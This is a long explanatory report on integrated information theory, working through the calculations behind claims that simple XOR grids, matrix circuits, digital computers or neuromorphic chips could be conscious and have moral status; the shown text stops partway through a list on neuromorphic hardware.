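# The moral status of simple physical systems with high integrated information

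## What does integrated information theory claim, and what is moral status?

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his colleagues have developed since 2004. According to IIT, consciousness depends on how the parts of a physical system constrain one another, not on what the system is made of or what it does for anyone outside it. Many philosophers hold that conscious beings have moral status, meaning that they matter morally for their own sake. Together, these views raise the question of whether a very simple circuit, which most people would assume has no mind, could have moral status.

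The standard example is a grid of XOR gates, each of which feeds its output to its nearest neighbours. An XOR gate is a logic gate that outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. If every gate starts at 0, the whole grid stays at 0 and computes nothing useful. Yet the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2024) explains in *A bit more fun with Integrated Information Theory* that, on a simplified version of the theory's measure, the integrated information of such a grid can grow with the square root of the number of gates. Pruss has an impractically large grid in mind, but there is no upper limit to the score a grid could reach with enough gates.

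Tononi accepts the conclusion. In *Giulio Tononi and Me* (2014), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Tononi answered an earlier critique by saying that a square grid of XOR gates is conscious. The philosopher Adam Pautz, in *What is IIT?* (2018), counts this among the theory's problems, since very simple systems may have arbitrarily large amounts of integrated information. The theory's starting point helps explain why someone would accept such a result.

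### From experience to physics

Tononi begins with experience itself, whereas most scientists who study consciousness begin with behaviour or the brain and look for whatever accompanies people's reports of experience. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) sets out the 4.0 version of his theory in full. This version rests on six claims, called axioms, that its proponents take to be true of every conceivable experience. For each axiom, they propose a matching requirement on physical systems, called a postulate.

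| Axiom | Claim about every experience | Requirement on the physical system |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | There is something, not nothing. | Its units can undergo effects and produce them. |
| Intrinsicality | The experience exists for itself. | It has causes and effects within itself. |
| Information | The experience is specific: it is this one. | Its current state selects one particular cause and one particular effect. |
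| Integration | The experience is one whole. | The units select that cause and effect together, in a way that separate groups of them could not. |
| Exclusion | The experience is definite, with neither more nor less in it. | One definite set of units does the selecting. |
| Composition | The experience has a structure of parts and relations. | Subsets of the units have causes and effects of their own, and these overlap. |

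Albantakis and colleagues describe the move from the middle column to the right-hand one as an inference to a good explanation, not a deduction. It depends on the view that to exist physically is to have causal power, meaning the ability to affect other things and be affected by them. Someone could accept all six axioms and still reject this step. Some axioms are also less secure than others. In *Integrated information theory*, a sympathetic but critical review, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) point out that exclusion is not obvious from introspection, though they think it is a reasonable assumption.

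Albantakis and colleagues also hold that the list is complete, which is important for the case of the grid. They consider other candidates, including a sense of self, the feeling of passing time, reference to a world outside, and mood, and reject each because an experience without it is conceivable. On their view, it follows that a physical system needs nothing beyond the six requirements to be conscious. Thinking, having a body and caring about anything are therefore excluded as requirements before the mathematics is introduced.

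### What the theory measures

The calculation starts from a table that gives, for each possible state of a set of units, the probability of each possible next state. An investigator would fill in the table by putting the system into each state in turn and recording which state follows, since watching the system run undisturbed might reveal only a few of its states. The investigator then uses the table to find the past state and the next state that have the strongest causal tie to the current state.

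Then comes the test for integration. Cut the set of units into parts, replace the signals that cross the cut with random noise, and check how far the probability of the selected next state falls. If p is that probability in the intact system and p_cut is the same probability after the cut, the loss is

φ_e = p × log₂(p / p_cut).

When the cut makes no difference, the ratio is 1 and the loss is 0. A parallel formula gives the loss for the past. The system integrated information, φ_s, is the smaller of the two losses, measured at the cut that does the least damage relative to the number of connections it could sever. If two parts of a system are weakly connected, φ_s can be low however densely each part is wired. A cut can also sever connections in one direction only, so a feed-forward system, in which signals never loop back, always scores 0.

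Overlapping sets of units, such as a whole brain, the same brain minus one neuron, and its visual cortex alone, often all have some φ_s. By the rule of exclusion, only the set with the highest value is conscious, and Tononi calls such a set a complex. Albantakis and colleagues work through a network of three units in which one pair has a φ_s of 0.17, the full trio has 0.13, and one member of the pair has 0.06 by itself. The pair is therefore the complex, and the trio has no experience, even though it is only slightly less integrated. The same rule determines the grain of description. A brain can be described in neurons or in atoms, and in milliseconds or in minutes, and according to the theory the right grain is the one at which φ_s is highest.

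The theory uses φ_s to determine what is conscious, and a further object, the cause-effect structure, to describe what the experience is like. To build this structure, one checks whether each subset of units in the complex has an irreducible cause and effect of its own within the system. A subset contributes a "distinction" if it has such a cause and effect and they agree with those of the system as a whole. A "relation" binds distinctions that concern the same units in the same state. Φ is the sum of the integrated information of all the distinctions and relations, and the theory's proponents call it the quantity of consciousness.

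A system's φ_s and Φ can differ greatly. Albantakis and colleagues describe a ring of six units, each copying the one before it with a little noise. The ring forms a complex with a φ_s of 1.74, but its Φ is only 7.65, because no group of units in it has a cause and effect beyond those of its members. Another system they describe, six units with varied cross-connections, has 24 distinctions, more than 600,000 relations and a Φ of 6,747. However, Barrett and colleagues warn against reading a higher Φ simply as "more conscious", and would replace the single figure with several.

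Finally, Albantakis and colleagues claim that the experience is identical to the cause-effect structure, rather than something the structure produces or accompanies. On this view, if the wall of gates forms a complex with a rich structure, it needs nothing else to have an experience.

### Why behaviour plays no part

None of these definitions includes a term for solving problems or responding to the world. This follows from intrinsicality, because only causes and effects inside the system count and anything outside it is treated as fixed background.

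Albantakis and colleagues illustrate the consequence with three small circuits, any of which could run a tollbooth that opens its gate after eight coins. All three give the same outputs for the same inputs and step through matching sequences of overall states, but their internal wiring differs, and so do their scores. One has a Φ of 21.01 and another a Φ of 3.64. In the third, signals between some of the units run only one way, so φ_s is 0 and the circuit splits into two smaller complexes. More generally, a feed-forward system can reproduce the behaviour of any looping system with discrete states. If the theory is right, an unconscious system could therefore do anything a conscious being does. Tononi and Koch (2014) conclude in *Consciousness* that a digital computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain would experience next to nothing.

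The grid is the opposite case, since it shows no behaviour but is conscious according to the theory. The theory's proponents distinguish inactive units from inactivated ones. An inactive unit is off but could have been on, so it still affects the table of probabilities, whereas an inactivated unit can no longer change and contributes nothing. In a network of five units, Albantakis and colleagues found that switching one unit off raised Φ slightly from 10.79, whereas disabling the same unit cut Φ to 3.31. A system that stays in one state can therefore have a rich cause-effect structure, and they suggest that its experience might resemble the "pure presence" that some meditators describe. On this account, the grid's inactivity is not evidence against its being conscious.

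Tononi and Koch also argue, independently of the theory, that behaviour is a misleading guide to consciousness. A sleepwalker may walk and talk while experiencing little or nothing, and a dreamer lies still during a vivid experience. These are good examples of consciousness and behaviour separating for a few hours in a creature that usually has both, and the dreamer can wake up and describe the experience. The claim that something like the grid could be conscious without ever behaving is much stronger, and it has to rest on the theory.

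### Integration in two bits

The full calculation is laborious even for small networks, but an older and simpler measure shows the idea in miniature. It is the one that Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, used in 2014 to argue that circuits for routine error-correcting arithmetic could outscore a human brain. Call it partition-based Φ. Divide a system into two parts, A and B. Hold B at its current value, feed A random values, and measure in bits how unpredictable B's next state becomes. That is the effective information from A to B:

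EI(A→B) = H(next state of B, with A random and B fixed),

where H is Shannon's entropy, the standard measure of unpredictability. Do the same from B to A and add the two figures. Partition-based Φ is the total at the weakest division of the system, with an adjustment for the fact that a very small part cannot carry much information whatever its connections.

A system of two bits, A and B, can be divided in only one way, with one bit on each side. Suppose that at every step each bit takes the other's value. Randomising A then makes B's next value random, with 1 bit of entropy. The same holds in the other direction, so Φ is 2 bits. If each bit instead copies itself, B's next value is its current value, which we have held fixed, so randomising A changes nothing. Both directions give 0, so Φ is 0.

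If both systems start with their bits at 0, they will stay that way forever and look identical to an observer. They differ in what would have happened if one of the bits had been 1. The score depends on such possibilities, so even a grid whose state never changes can have one.

The contrast survives in later versions of the theory. In *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy*, Griffith (2026) used the formulas of 2008, 2014 and 2023 to compute the cause-side integration of the same two systems, averaged over their states, and got 2 and 0 each time. Griffith thinks the 2 is a mistake because information from both bits never comes together anywhere in the cross-copying pair. If a brain consisted of two hemispheres that merely swapped their states, he would not credit it with a single experience. He also reports that a 2025 revision sets the cause-side measure to 0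 for every deterministic system by design. That would rule out a grid of perfectly reliable gates, but it doesn't settle what a grid of slightly unreliable gates would score.

### Strong and weak IIT

Nobody has calculated Φ for a brain or any other real physical system, and Barrett and colleagues argue that it is not well defined for real systems. Researchers have measured only proxies for Φ.

The most successful proxy is the perturbational complexity index. Experimenters send a magnetic pulse through the skull into the cortex and record the electrical response with electrodes on the scalp. In a conscious person the response spreads widely and differs from one electrode to the next. In deep sleep and under anaesthesia it stays near the site of the pulse and looks much the same everywhere. The index expresses that variety as a number, which is reliably lower in those states than in quiet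 wakefulness. Clinicians have used it to assess brain-injured patients who cannot show whether they are aware. Barrett and colleagues find it hard to imagine anyone developing the index without some version of IIT.

However, how well the index supports IIT depends on the version of the theory. Barrett and colleagues distinguish between strong and weak IIT. Strong IIT is the theory as Albantakis and colleagues state it, on which experience is identical to these quantities wherever in the universe they occur. Weak IIT claims only that measures of integration and information track consciousness, and help to explain it, in particular settings such as the human brain. The index fits the weak claim well. But it does not measure φ_s or Φ, and its results are arguably just as compatible with rival theories, including global workspace theory, on which a mental content becomes conscious when the brain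 makes it available to many of its systems at once.

Weak IIT implies nothing about whether a grid of logic gates is conscious. Experiments that compare waking and sleeping brains cannot show that integrated information would amount to experience in such a grid. The question of the grid's moral status arises only if strong IIT is true, or has enough chance of being true to take seriously.

### The moral terms

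This report concerns phenomenal consciousness. A system is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. Shepherd and Levy (2020), in *Consciousness and Morality*, distinguish this from access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning, planning and controlling action. A grid of XOR gates doesn't reason or plan, so if it is conscious, it is only phenomenally conscious. Some experiences also have valence, meaning that they are pleasant or unpleasant.

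A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that one can wrong it. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog, but slashing a painting may wrong its owner rather than the painting. Shepherd and Levy write that moral status, at a minimum, gives others some reason not to harm or kill the being or frustrate its interests. Moral weight is how much those interests count against the interests of others. Two beings can both have moral status but differ greatly in moral weight.

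Consciousness is widely thought to matter for moral status because a being with experiences, unlike a stone, can fare well or badly from its own point of view. Suffering is the clearest case, since many philosophers hold that it is bad in itself and gives anyone who could end it a reason to do so.

Public reactions suggest that many people link moral status to consciousness. In 2006 researchers asked a patient diagnosed as vegetative to imagine playing tennis, and her brain scans matched those of healthy volunteers. Many people took such findings to mean that patients like her had a higher moral status than previously supposed. But a patient who can follow instructions plainly has more than bare experience, so we can't tell from this case how much people were reacting to the experience alone. Levy, for one, argues that a serious interest in continuing to live depends on access consciousness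 because it requires plans and desires about the future, which a grid does not have.

People who base moral status on phenomenal consciousness disagree about what kind is needed. According to narrow sentientism, only beings capable of valenced experience have moral status, while according to wide sentientism any phenomenal consciousness is enough. A grid that experienced something but felt neither pleasure nor pain would have moral status only on the wide view.

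## How can a circuit that does nothing intelligent score so high?

In 2014, Aaronson described a system that multiplies a list of numbers by a fixed matrix, which is routine arithmetic, and calculated that its partition-based Φ is half of all the information the system can hold. Φ can therefore be made as large as one likes by using a larger matrix. Tononi introduced the grid of XOR gates in his reply. In both cases, a high score requires only that the parts depend heavily on each other however the system is divided, and very simple rules can produce that dependence.

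### Multiplying by a matrix

The system has n components. Each holds a whole number from 0 to p − 1, where p is prime. All arithmetic is modulo p, which means we divide each result by p and keep the remainder. At each step, every component's new value is a weighted sum of all the current values. The weights for each component form one row of the matrix.

This makes effective information easy to calculate. With B fixed and A random, each new value in B is a constant plus a weighted sum of A's values, so the only weights that matter are those in B's rows and A's columns. That block of the matrix has a rank, which is the number of its rows that are independent, in the sense that none of them is a combination of the others. If the rank is r, B's new values can form p^r combinations, all equally likely, and so

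EI(A→B) = r × log₂ p.

The rank of a block is at most the smaller of its number of rows and its number of columns. A block that reaches this limit has full rank and passes on as much information as a block of that shape can. To score well at every division, a matrix needs full rank in all of its blocks, not just as a whole. The identity matrix has full rank as a whole, but it leaves every component as it was, so nothing passes between components and its Φ is 0.

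Aaronson chose the Vandermonde matrix, V, whose entry in row i and column j is i^(j−1). Its first row is all ones, its second row lists the powers of 2, its third the powers of 3, and so on. If p is large enough, every block of V has full rank. (A small prime can spoil this. Modulo 7, the row 1, 2, 4, 8 becomes 1, 2, 4, 1, and a block made from the first and last columns of the top two rows then has rank 1 instead of 2.) At every division of the system, therefore,

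EI(A→B) = EI(B→A) = min(|A|, |B|) × log₂ p,

where |A| and |B| are the numbers of components in the two parts. No matrix could do better.

This leaves Φ undefined. The measure adjusts for small parts by taking the ratio of each division's total to the size of its smaller part. Φ is then the original total for the division with the lowest ratio. With V, every division has the same ratio, 2 log₂ p, so any of them could count as the weakest. Their totals range from 2 log₂ p, when one component stands alone, to n log₂ p, when the parts are equal.

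Aaronson broke the tie with a second matrix, W, which consists of the first n/2 rows of V with each row used twice (he takes n to be a multiple of 4). Split the system in half and keep both copies of each row on the same side. Each half now has only n/4 different rows, so only half as much information crosses in each direction. This division has a ratio of log₂ p. If the smaller part instead holds a fraction c of the components, the ratio is at least

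[½ + min(1, 1/(2c) − ½)] × log₂ p,

which is greater than log₂ p whenever c is below ½. The even split is therefore the weakest division, and

Φ = (n/2) log₂ p.

This is a proof, given the fact about full rank. Aaronson calls the change from V to W an "ironic little hack" because he reduced the system's information flow to give it a definite, large score. He takes this as a sign that the measure is not robust.

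### Four numbers modulo 11

A small case shows where the figure comes from. Let n be 4 and p be 11. The first two rows of V are (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 4, 8), and W uses each of them twice. If the current values are x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄, components 1 and 2 both become

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄,

and components 3 and 4 both become

x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₃ + 8x₄,

in each case modulo 11. One component can hold log₂ 11, or about 3.46 bits, so the whole system can hold 13.84 bits.

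Separate components 1 and 2 from components 3 and 4, and randomise the first pair. Components 3 and 4 become unpredictable, but they always take the same value as each other, so together they carry only 3.46 bits. The same holds in the other direction. There are seven ways to divide four components in two, and they fall into three types:

| Division | A→B (bits) | B→A (bits) | Total | Total ÷ size of smaller part |
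|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} and {3, 4}: copies together | 3.46 | 3.46 | 6.92 | 3.46 |
| {1, 3} and {2, 4}, or {1, 4} and {2, 3}: copies apart | 6.92 | 6.92 | 13.84 | 6.92 |
| One component and the other three (four ways) | 3.46 | 3.46 | 6.92 | 6.92 |

The division that keeps the copies together has the lowest ratio, so Φ is 2 log₂ 11 (about 6.9 bits), which is half of the system's capacity.

### What the matrix is for

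Multiplying the four numbers by V evaluates the polynomial x₁ + x₂t + x₃t² + x₄t³, which has those numbers as its coefficients, at different values of t. The row (1, 1, 1, 1) gives the polynomial's value at t = 1, and the row (1, 2, 4, 8) gives its value at t = 2. Multiplying by W evaluates the polynomial at half as many points and gives each value twice.

Engineers use this operation in Reed–Solomon codes, which protect the data on CDs and DVDs. These codes spread each piece of a message over many stored values, so a player can recover the message even if a scratch destroys some of them. Polynomials work well for this because they make every set of outputs depend as strongly as possible on every set of inputs, and the same property gives a system a high partition-based Φ. Aaronson estimates that a system with about 10¹⁴ components would score above any plausible upper limit for the human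 brain. He thinks it absurd to call such a system conscious.

### Fewer wires

In W, every component takes input from every other. No ordinary logic gate has billions of inputs, so a real circuit would have to do the multiplication with many small gates. Aaronson himself notes that Φ might be much lower if calculated for those gates instead of the abstract rule.

He replies that circuits with few connections can also mix information widely. One example is the low-density parity-check code, another kind of error-correcting code, in which each output depends on only a few inputs. More generally, he suggests connecting logic gates according to an expander graph. He defines this as a graph with two columns of n nodes, in which any k nodes on the left connect to at least (1 + ε)k nodes on the right, or to all n if that is fewer, for some fixed ε > 0. Three connections per node are enough, and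 placing them at random can produce such a graph. Each group of gates, whatever its size, then influences a noticeably larger group.

Aaronson says he feels safe in claiming that someone could build a parity-check system with a provably large Φ, but he does not build one. Proving that Φ is large would take more than counting wires, because Φ depends on rank. Two XOR gates that read the same inputs pass on only 1 bit between them, however many wires lead to them. The choice of gate also matters. If one input to an AND gate is 0, the output is 0 whatever the other input is, whereas a single random input to an XOR gate makes the output equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the other inputs are. A commenter on Aaronson's post objected that a large enough expander could compute almost anything, depending on the gates at its nodes. Aaronson answered that he meant one simple gate throughout, such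 as XOR.

### Grids and lines

Expanders are awkward to build because their wires take up so much space, whereas a grid needs only short wires. In a 100 by 100 grid of 10,000 XOR gates, each reading its nearest neighbours, a cut down the middle crosses about 100 links. If the left half is random, each of the 100 gates just to the right of the cut has one random input, so its next output is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The left half therefore passes 100 bits to the right, and another 100 pass the other way.

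If the same gates form a line, cutting it in half breaks one link, and 1 bit passes in each direction. With a million gates, the grid has 1,000 links across the middle and the line still has one. The grid's score therefore grows as the square root of n, while the line's stays constant, as Aaronson observed in his answer to Tononi. The adjustment for size does not change this. A single gate exchanges only 2 bits with the rest, but that is for a part of size 1, whereas halving the grid gives 200 bits for a part of size 5,000.

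The grid is much less efficient than the matrix W. Its score of 200 bits is 2% of its capacity, and the share falls to 0.2% at a million gates, while W's score is always half its capacity. A grid would need more than 10²⁸ gates to match the score of a W with 10¹⁴ components.

Some later writers call these lattices "expander grids", but a two-dimensional grid is not an expander in the strict sense. A block of 50 by 50 gates inside a larger grid influences 2,700 gates, 8% more than it contains. A block of 5,000 by 5,000 influences only 0.08% more than it contains. In a true expander, the excess could not fall below some fixed percentage. In his slides for the talk *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness*, Aaronson (2019) said that a large Φ requires an expander-like pattern of dependence, and then gave the grid as an even simpler counterexample. The two statements are consistent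 if "large" in the first means large for the number of components, because a grid's Φ is small for its size but grows as the grid gets bigger.

### One-way circuits and slow circuits

As first described, W turns one list into another and stops. IIT 4.0 assigns a φ_s of 0 to any system without feedback like this. Aaronson's remedy is to feed the output back in, so the system goes from x to Wx, then to W²x, and so on. He says the integrated information should stay the same, which is easy to confirm for the older measure, partition-based Φ. It is calculated one step at a time, every step applies the same matrix, and the entropies do not depend on the current values. In the example with four numbers, the system soon visits only the 121 states in which the copies agree, out of 14,641. This does not change Φ, because the calculation also counts states that the system never reaches.

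Even without this remedy, a one-way circuit can apparently score well on the older measure. Pruss (2024), in *Integrated Information Theory doesn't seem to get integrated information right*, discusses systems with input components that never change and output components that each depend on a few inputs. In one example, each cell in a second grid shows 1 when an odd number of the neighbouring points in the first grid show 1. Pruss finds it a little surprising that such a system could count as integrated, since its inputs do not depend on its outputs, and he notes that nobody has yet given the details of a proof. Under IIT 4.0, the pair of grids scores 0 because it is one-way.

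Pruss's main objection is about timing. Suppose the second grid has 10,000 cells and updates them one by one, using a 14-bit counter to track which cell is next. Only one cell changes at each step, so the information that crosses a roughly even division of the grid is limited to the counter's 14 bits and the few inputs that the cell reads, instead of about 100 bits each way. After 10,000 steps, the results are the same as if all the cells had changed together. Pruss concludes that the measure fails to capture integration.

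Pruss's conclusion depends on the assumption that two circuits with the same results must be equally integrated. Proponents of IIT reject that assumption, as their example of the three tollbooth circuits shows. Pruss also suggests a repair: calculate Φ over blocks of several steps and take the highest value. But he worries that planetary weather would then have superhuman consciousness, since small changes in the weather eventually affect everything. IIT 4.0 already has a similar rule, which selects the time grain with the highest φ_s. His worry does not apply directly to IIT 4.0, though, because IIT 4.0 also gives lower scores to systems whose next state is uncertain.

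### Duplicate parts under IIT 4.0

Tononi pointed out in his reply that Aaronson had not used IIT 3.0, then the current version of the theory, but he did not base his argument on this. The versions differ in ways that matter here. IIT 3.0 first worked out the causes and effects of a system's parts, then tested whether the resulting structure was integrated. It compared probability distributions by how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. IIT 4.0 drops that comparison and tests the system for integration first.

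W scores poorly under IIT 4.0. For the past, the formula multiplies the loss from a cut by the probability of the selected cause, which is low if many earlier states could have led to the present one. Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2022) demonstrate this effect in *System Integrated Information*, using a network of four units, each with a different function. The network's intrinsic information, which measures the system's power over its own states before any cut, is 4 for the past. It falls to 1.5 when they give one unit the same function as another.

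W is made entirely of such duplicates, which gave it a definite score on the old measure but make its score on the new one very low. In the example with four numbers, every state that the system can reach has 121 possible predecessors, each with probability 1/121. A cut can remove at most the system's full 13.84 bits, so φ_s is at most 13.84/121, or about 0.11. The number of predecessors, p^(n/2), grows so fast that φ_s approaches 0 in larger systems.

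V does not need the trick, because Albantakis and colleagues add a tie-breaking rule that selects, among equally weak divisions, the one with the largest loss. Each state of V has exactly one predecessor, and cutting any of a component's inputs makes its next value completely unpredictable. Working by hand from the definitions then gives a φ_s of n log₂ p, or 13.84 for four numbers modulo 11. No smaller set of components scores as high, so the whole system is a complex, and its φ_s still grows without limit.

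V's Φ, however, is small. In IIT 4.0, a group of components contributes a distinction only if it has an effect when everything outside the group is random. No group smaller than the whole system meets that condition in V, because one random input can scramble any output. The structure therefore contains a single distinction and at most one relation. This limits Φ to 2n log₂ p, or about 28 in the small example, compared with 6,747 for the six-unit lattice mentioned earlier. By the theory's current standard, Aaronson's original matrix would be conscious, but its experience would contain far less than its level of integration suggests.

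### Does a large grid hold together?

Under IIT 4.0, the answer for the grid depends on details that the phrase "a grid of XOR gates" leaves open. In the smallest square grid, four gates each read their two neighbours. Diagonally opposite gates read the same pair, so they are duplicates, and each state the grid can reach has four possible predecessors. If each gate also reads its own state, no two gates are duplicates and every state has just one predecessor.

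Suppose a grid of 10,000 perfectly reliable gates has no such duplication. Cutting it down the middle then removes 1 bit for each gate beside the cut, about 200 bits in all, just as on the older measure. This suggests, but does not prove, that φ_s also grows as the square root of n. A proof would have to cover all the other divisions, including those that cut in one direction only, and show that no smaller set of gates scores higher. In any case, the 2025 revision that Griffith describes would reduce the score of a perfectly reliable grid to 0.

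Real gates make occasional errors, and in IIT 4.0 these can greatly reduce the φ_s of large systems. The formula for φ_s multiplies the loss from a cut by the probability that the whole system enters the selected state, which requires every unit to work correctly. In the ring of six units described earlier, each unit copies its neighbour correctly about 98% of the time, and all six do so about 90% of the time. This is the main reason why cutting two links gives a value of 1.74 there, rather than the 2 it would give in a perfect ring. If 10,000 gates are each right 99% of the time, the chance that all of them are right is about 1 in 10⁴⁴. The φ_s of the whole grid would be practically 0, small patches would score much higher, and the grid would break up into many small complexes. If the gates are right 99.999% of the time, the chance is about 90%, and φ_s is only slightly reduced.

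Albantakis and colleagues conclude that, in general, systems with uncertain or duplicated causes and effects cannot form large complexes. The same calculation could undermine their account of the brain, which has billions of neurons. They answer that neurons are thought to behave almost deterministically when background conditions are well controlled.

The exact calculations cover only very small networks. Albantakis and colleagues analyzed the six-unit lattice that forms a single complex and a slightly modified version in which only four units form the complex, because those four have a φ_s of 0.15 and the full set scores a little less. Marshall and colleagues examined eight units that split into three complexes: one unit that mostly influences itself (φ_s = 0.49), a cluster of five (0.12), and a noisy pair (0.06). These results show how easily a connected network can fail to form a single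 complex under the rule of exclusion, but the networks consist of noisy threshold units with unequal connections, not XOR gates.

One clear advantage of a uniform grid is that no part of it is only weakly connected to the rest. Marshall and colleagues found that φ_s was 48% of the intrinsic information in a symmetrical network of four units, but 10% when one unit was only weakly attached to the others. Albantakis and colleagues say that lattices of specialised units, which have different functions but overlapping connections, are particularly well suited to forming large complexes. They base this on preliminary work that they do not show.

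The main general results are upper limits. Marshall and colleagues proved that the loss from a cut cannot exceed the number of connections it could sever. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2023) point out in *Upper bounds for integrated information* that n two-state units can therefore have a φ_s of at most n(n − 1). For 10,000 units that is nearly 100 million, but an XOR grid of that size can have a φ_s of at most 10,000, because each gate can lose only 1 bit however many of its inputs are cut.

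Zaeemzadeh and Tononi focus mainly on Φ, which has vastly higher limits. Ten units could have up to 1,023 distinctions and about 10³⁰⁸ relations. For n units, the upper bound on Φ grows roughly as n² × 2^(2ⁿ). They prove that no system of more than one unit can have every distinction at its maximum, because a group that reaches its maximum prevents the groups inside it from doing so over the same units. They also show that the total for relations is highest when distinctions that cover the same number of units are equally strong. Random wiring cannot achieve this, but a regular grid might, so they name densely connected, grid-like systems as the candidates for a very high Φ.

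They also analyzed a relative of Aaronson's circuits, a seven-unit decoder for an error-correcting code called the Hamming code. The decoder maps each of its 128 states to the nearest of 16 valid code words. They added up the integrated information of its distinctions. This sum can be calculated whether or not the seven units form a complex, so it does not establish that the decoder would be conscious.

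Zaeemzadeh and Tononi's case for grids has the same gap. An upper limit is only the most that a system could score, and a large Φ counts only if the system is a single complex. They conjecture that a densely connected lattice would form one, but they have in mind the lattice in the cerebral cortex. A grid of XOR gates that each read four neighbours is sparse, and none of their theorems shows that a large one would form a single complex.

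## Which real devices might qualify?

A proof that a large grid of XOR gates forms a single complex would establish this only for the circuit diagram. IIT applies to physical causes, and the units in the diagram may not be the ones that matter in the finished chip.

One existing chip design comes close to a physical version of the grid. TinyTapeout's *384 Rule110 cell automata* describes a layout with more than 200 simple cells in a row. Each cell sets its next value from its own current value and those of its two neighbours, following a fixed rule called Rule 110, and all the cells update together. The cells are the units in the diagram, but on the chip each cell is a cluster of transistors, a shared clock triggers an update every cycle, and some versions add a bus for reading and writing the cells' values. Applying IIT to the chip requires working out which of these are its units.

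### From a diagram to a chip

The theory requires using whichever description gives the highest φ_s. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three choices in a description: how to divide the matter into components, how long a time step to use, and which differences between states to count. A chip's components could be gates, transistors or atoms. The time step could be a full clock cycle or a tiny fraction of one, and a voltage could count as high or low, or as one of a hundred levels.

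Albantakis and colleagues also say that a group of smaller parts can count as one unit only if it has more integrated information than any smaller set of its parts. Otherwise, they write, it would be possible to "make something out of nothing."

An ordinary XOR gate might fail this test. In common designs, signals run through the gate's transistors only from input to output, which would leave it with no integrated information. If the gate fails, it is not a unit, and we can't learn anything about the chip from a calculation that treats it as one. A circuit that stores a bit by feeding its output back into its input is more likely to pass. This argument is rough because real transistors also slightly affect their own inputs.

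The right grain may also depend on how reliable the parts are. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025), an update to the φ_s measure, gives an example of two units that each behave like an imperfect AND gate. Whether the pair scores higher as two small units or as one large unit depends on their error rate. Two chips with the same circuit diagram but different error rates could therefore have different units.

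Existing calculations for digital circuits are less detailed than this. In *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, Hanson and Walker (2020) designed a tollbooth circuit with three stored bits that influence one another, and found that Φ is above 0 in all eight of its states. But their calculation treats each stored bit as an indivisible unit, so it applies to the design and not to any chip built from it.

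### Why an ordinary computer would break up

The theory's proponents have analyzed one computer in some detail, though it too exists only as a model. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) compares a small system of logic units, the target, with a basic stored-program computer that simulates it. A later summary, *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025), reports that the target has four units and the computer has 117, and that the computer needs eight updates to simulate each step of the target. The computer keeps the target's current state in one set of registers and the target's rules in another. A selector circuit combines the two to find the next state, and a buffer holds that state until the clock lets the registers change. The computer reproduces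 the target's sequence of states for as long as both systems run.

The four-unit target is a single complex with a high Φ for its size. The whole computer has a φ_s of 0 and breaks up into 24 small complexes. None of these has a Φ above 6, while even the ring of six copying units described earlier does.

The clock helps explain why the whole computer's φ_s is 0. A computer's clock typically sends signals to the other parts and receives none from them, so blocking signals into the clock makes no difference, and one such cut is enough to bring φ_s to 0. Removing the clock from the set does not leave one big complex either, because the remaining parts communicate through a few narrow channels. *Only what exists can cause* (Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues, 2022) calls the computer an aggregate of "dust" and adds that its fragments, such as the clock and the memory registers, would have the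 same cause-effect structures whatever the computer was simulating.

Findlay and colleagues tested this by replacing the target's four units with four that follow Rule 110. The target's cause-effect structure changed substantially, while the computer's structures stayed simple and much the same.

One objection is that Marshall, Findlay and colleagues described the computer at the wrong grain. If we treat eight updates as one time step, and each register with its supporting circuits as one unit, the computer starts to look just like its target. They reply that these groupings do not match the computer's real units, and that the narrow channels would prevent a complex with high Φ anyway. An outside review, *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), similarly explains that Φ is low at every level of description because even a simulated network depends physically on components such as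 a serial processor. The reply relies heavily on the condition that units must themselves be integrated. Someone who rejects that condition could describe the computer in a way that matches its target much more closely.

Marshall, Findlay and colleagues argue that the computer could be enlarged indefinitely, until it could simulate anything, without changing how it breaks up into complexes. They limit this conclusion to conventional designs, in which separate modules handle memory and processing. Tononi and Koch had earlier suspected that computers would break up into many small complexes because each part of a digital circuit has few inputs and outputs. That reason is hard to accept for anyone who thinks the XOR grid is conscious, since its gates also have few inputs and outputs.

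### The grid and its simulation

Suppose a physical grid of 10,000 XOR gates forms a single complex. A laptop could store 10,000 bits, calculate each gate's next value one at a time, and list the exact states the grid would go through. According to IIT, the grid would be conscious and the laptop would not, apart from whatever its small parts experience. If every gate in the grid stays at 0, a program that repeatedly prints 10,000 zeros would produce the same sequence of states.

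In the grid, a change in one gate acts directly on its neighbours, whereas in the laptop, one value affects another only after the processor has fetched it from memory, used it and stored the result. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing whether AI systems are conscious, notes more generally that the steps of an algorithm may depend on each other in many directions while the hardware passes data one way through shared circuits.

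Tononi and Koch compare this to a computer simulation of a giant star, which does not bend space-time around the computer. The comparison holds if consciousness is a physical property like mass. But a simulated calculator really does add, because adding is a matter of producing the right outputs from the right inputs. Computational functionalists, who hold that carrying out the right computations is sufficient for consciousness, think consciousness is more like adding. The comparison therefore illustrates IIT's position but gives functionalists little reason to accept it.

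### Neuromorphic hardware

The theory's proponents are most open to machine consciousness in neuromorphic hardware, which consists of chips whose physical circuits copy the connection pattern of neurons instead of simulating it in software. Cerullo (2015), in *The Problem with Phi*, a critique of IIT, reports Tononi and Koch's claim that a neuromorphic device with connections and dynamics similar to the brain's would be conscious, unlike an equivalent simulation on a conventional computer. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a defence of the theory, likewise holds that a silicon brain would be conscious in the same sense that we are if its causal structure were very similar to ours. Such a device would be far more complicated than the grid, but the argument relies only on causal structure, so it would apply equally to a simple chip with the right connections.

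Several physical features would matter:

- **Feedback.** Without it, the whole network has a φ_s of 0, even if every artificial neuron has its own circuit.
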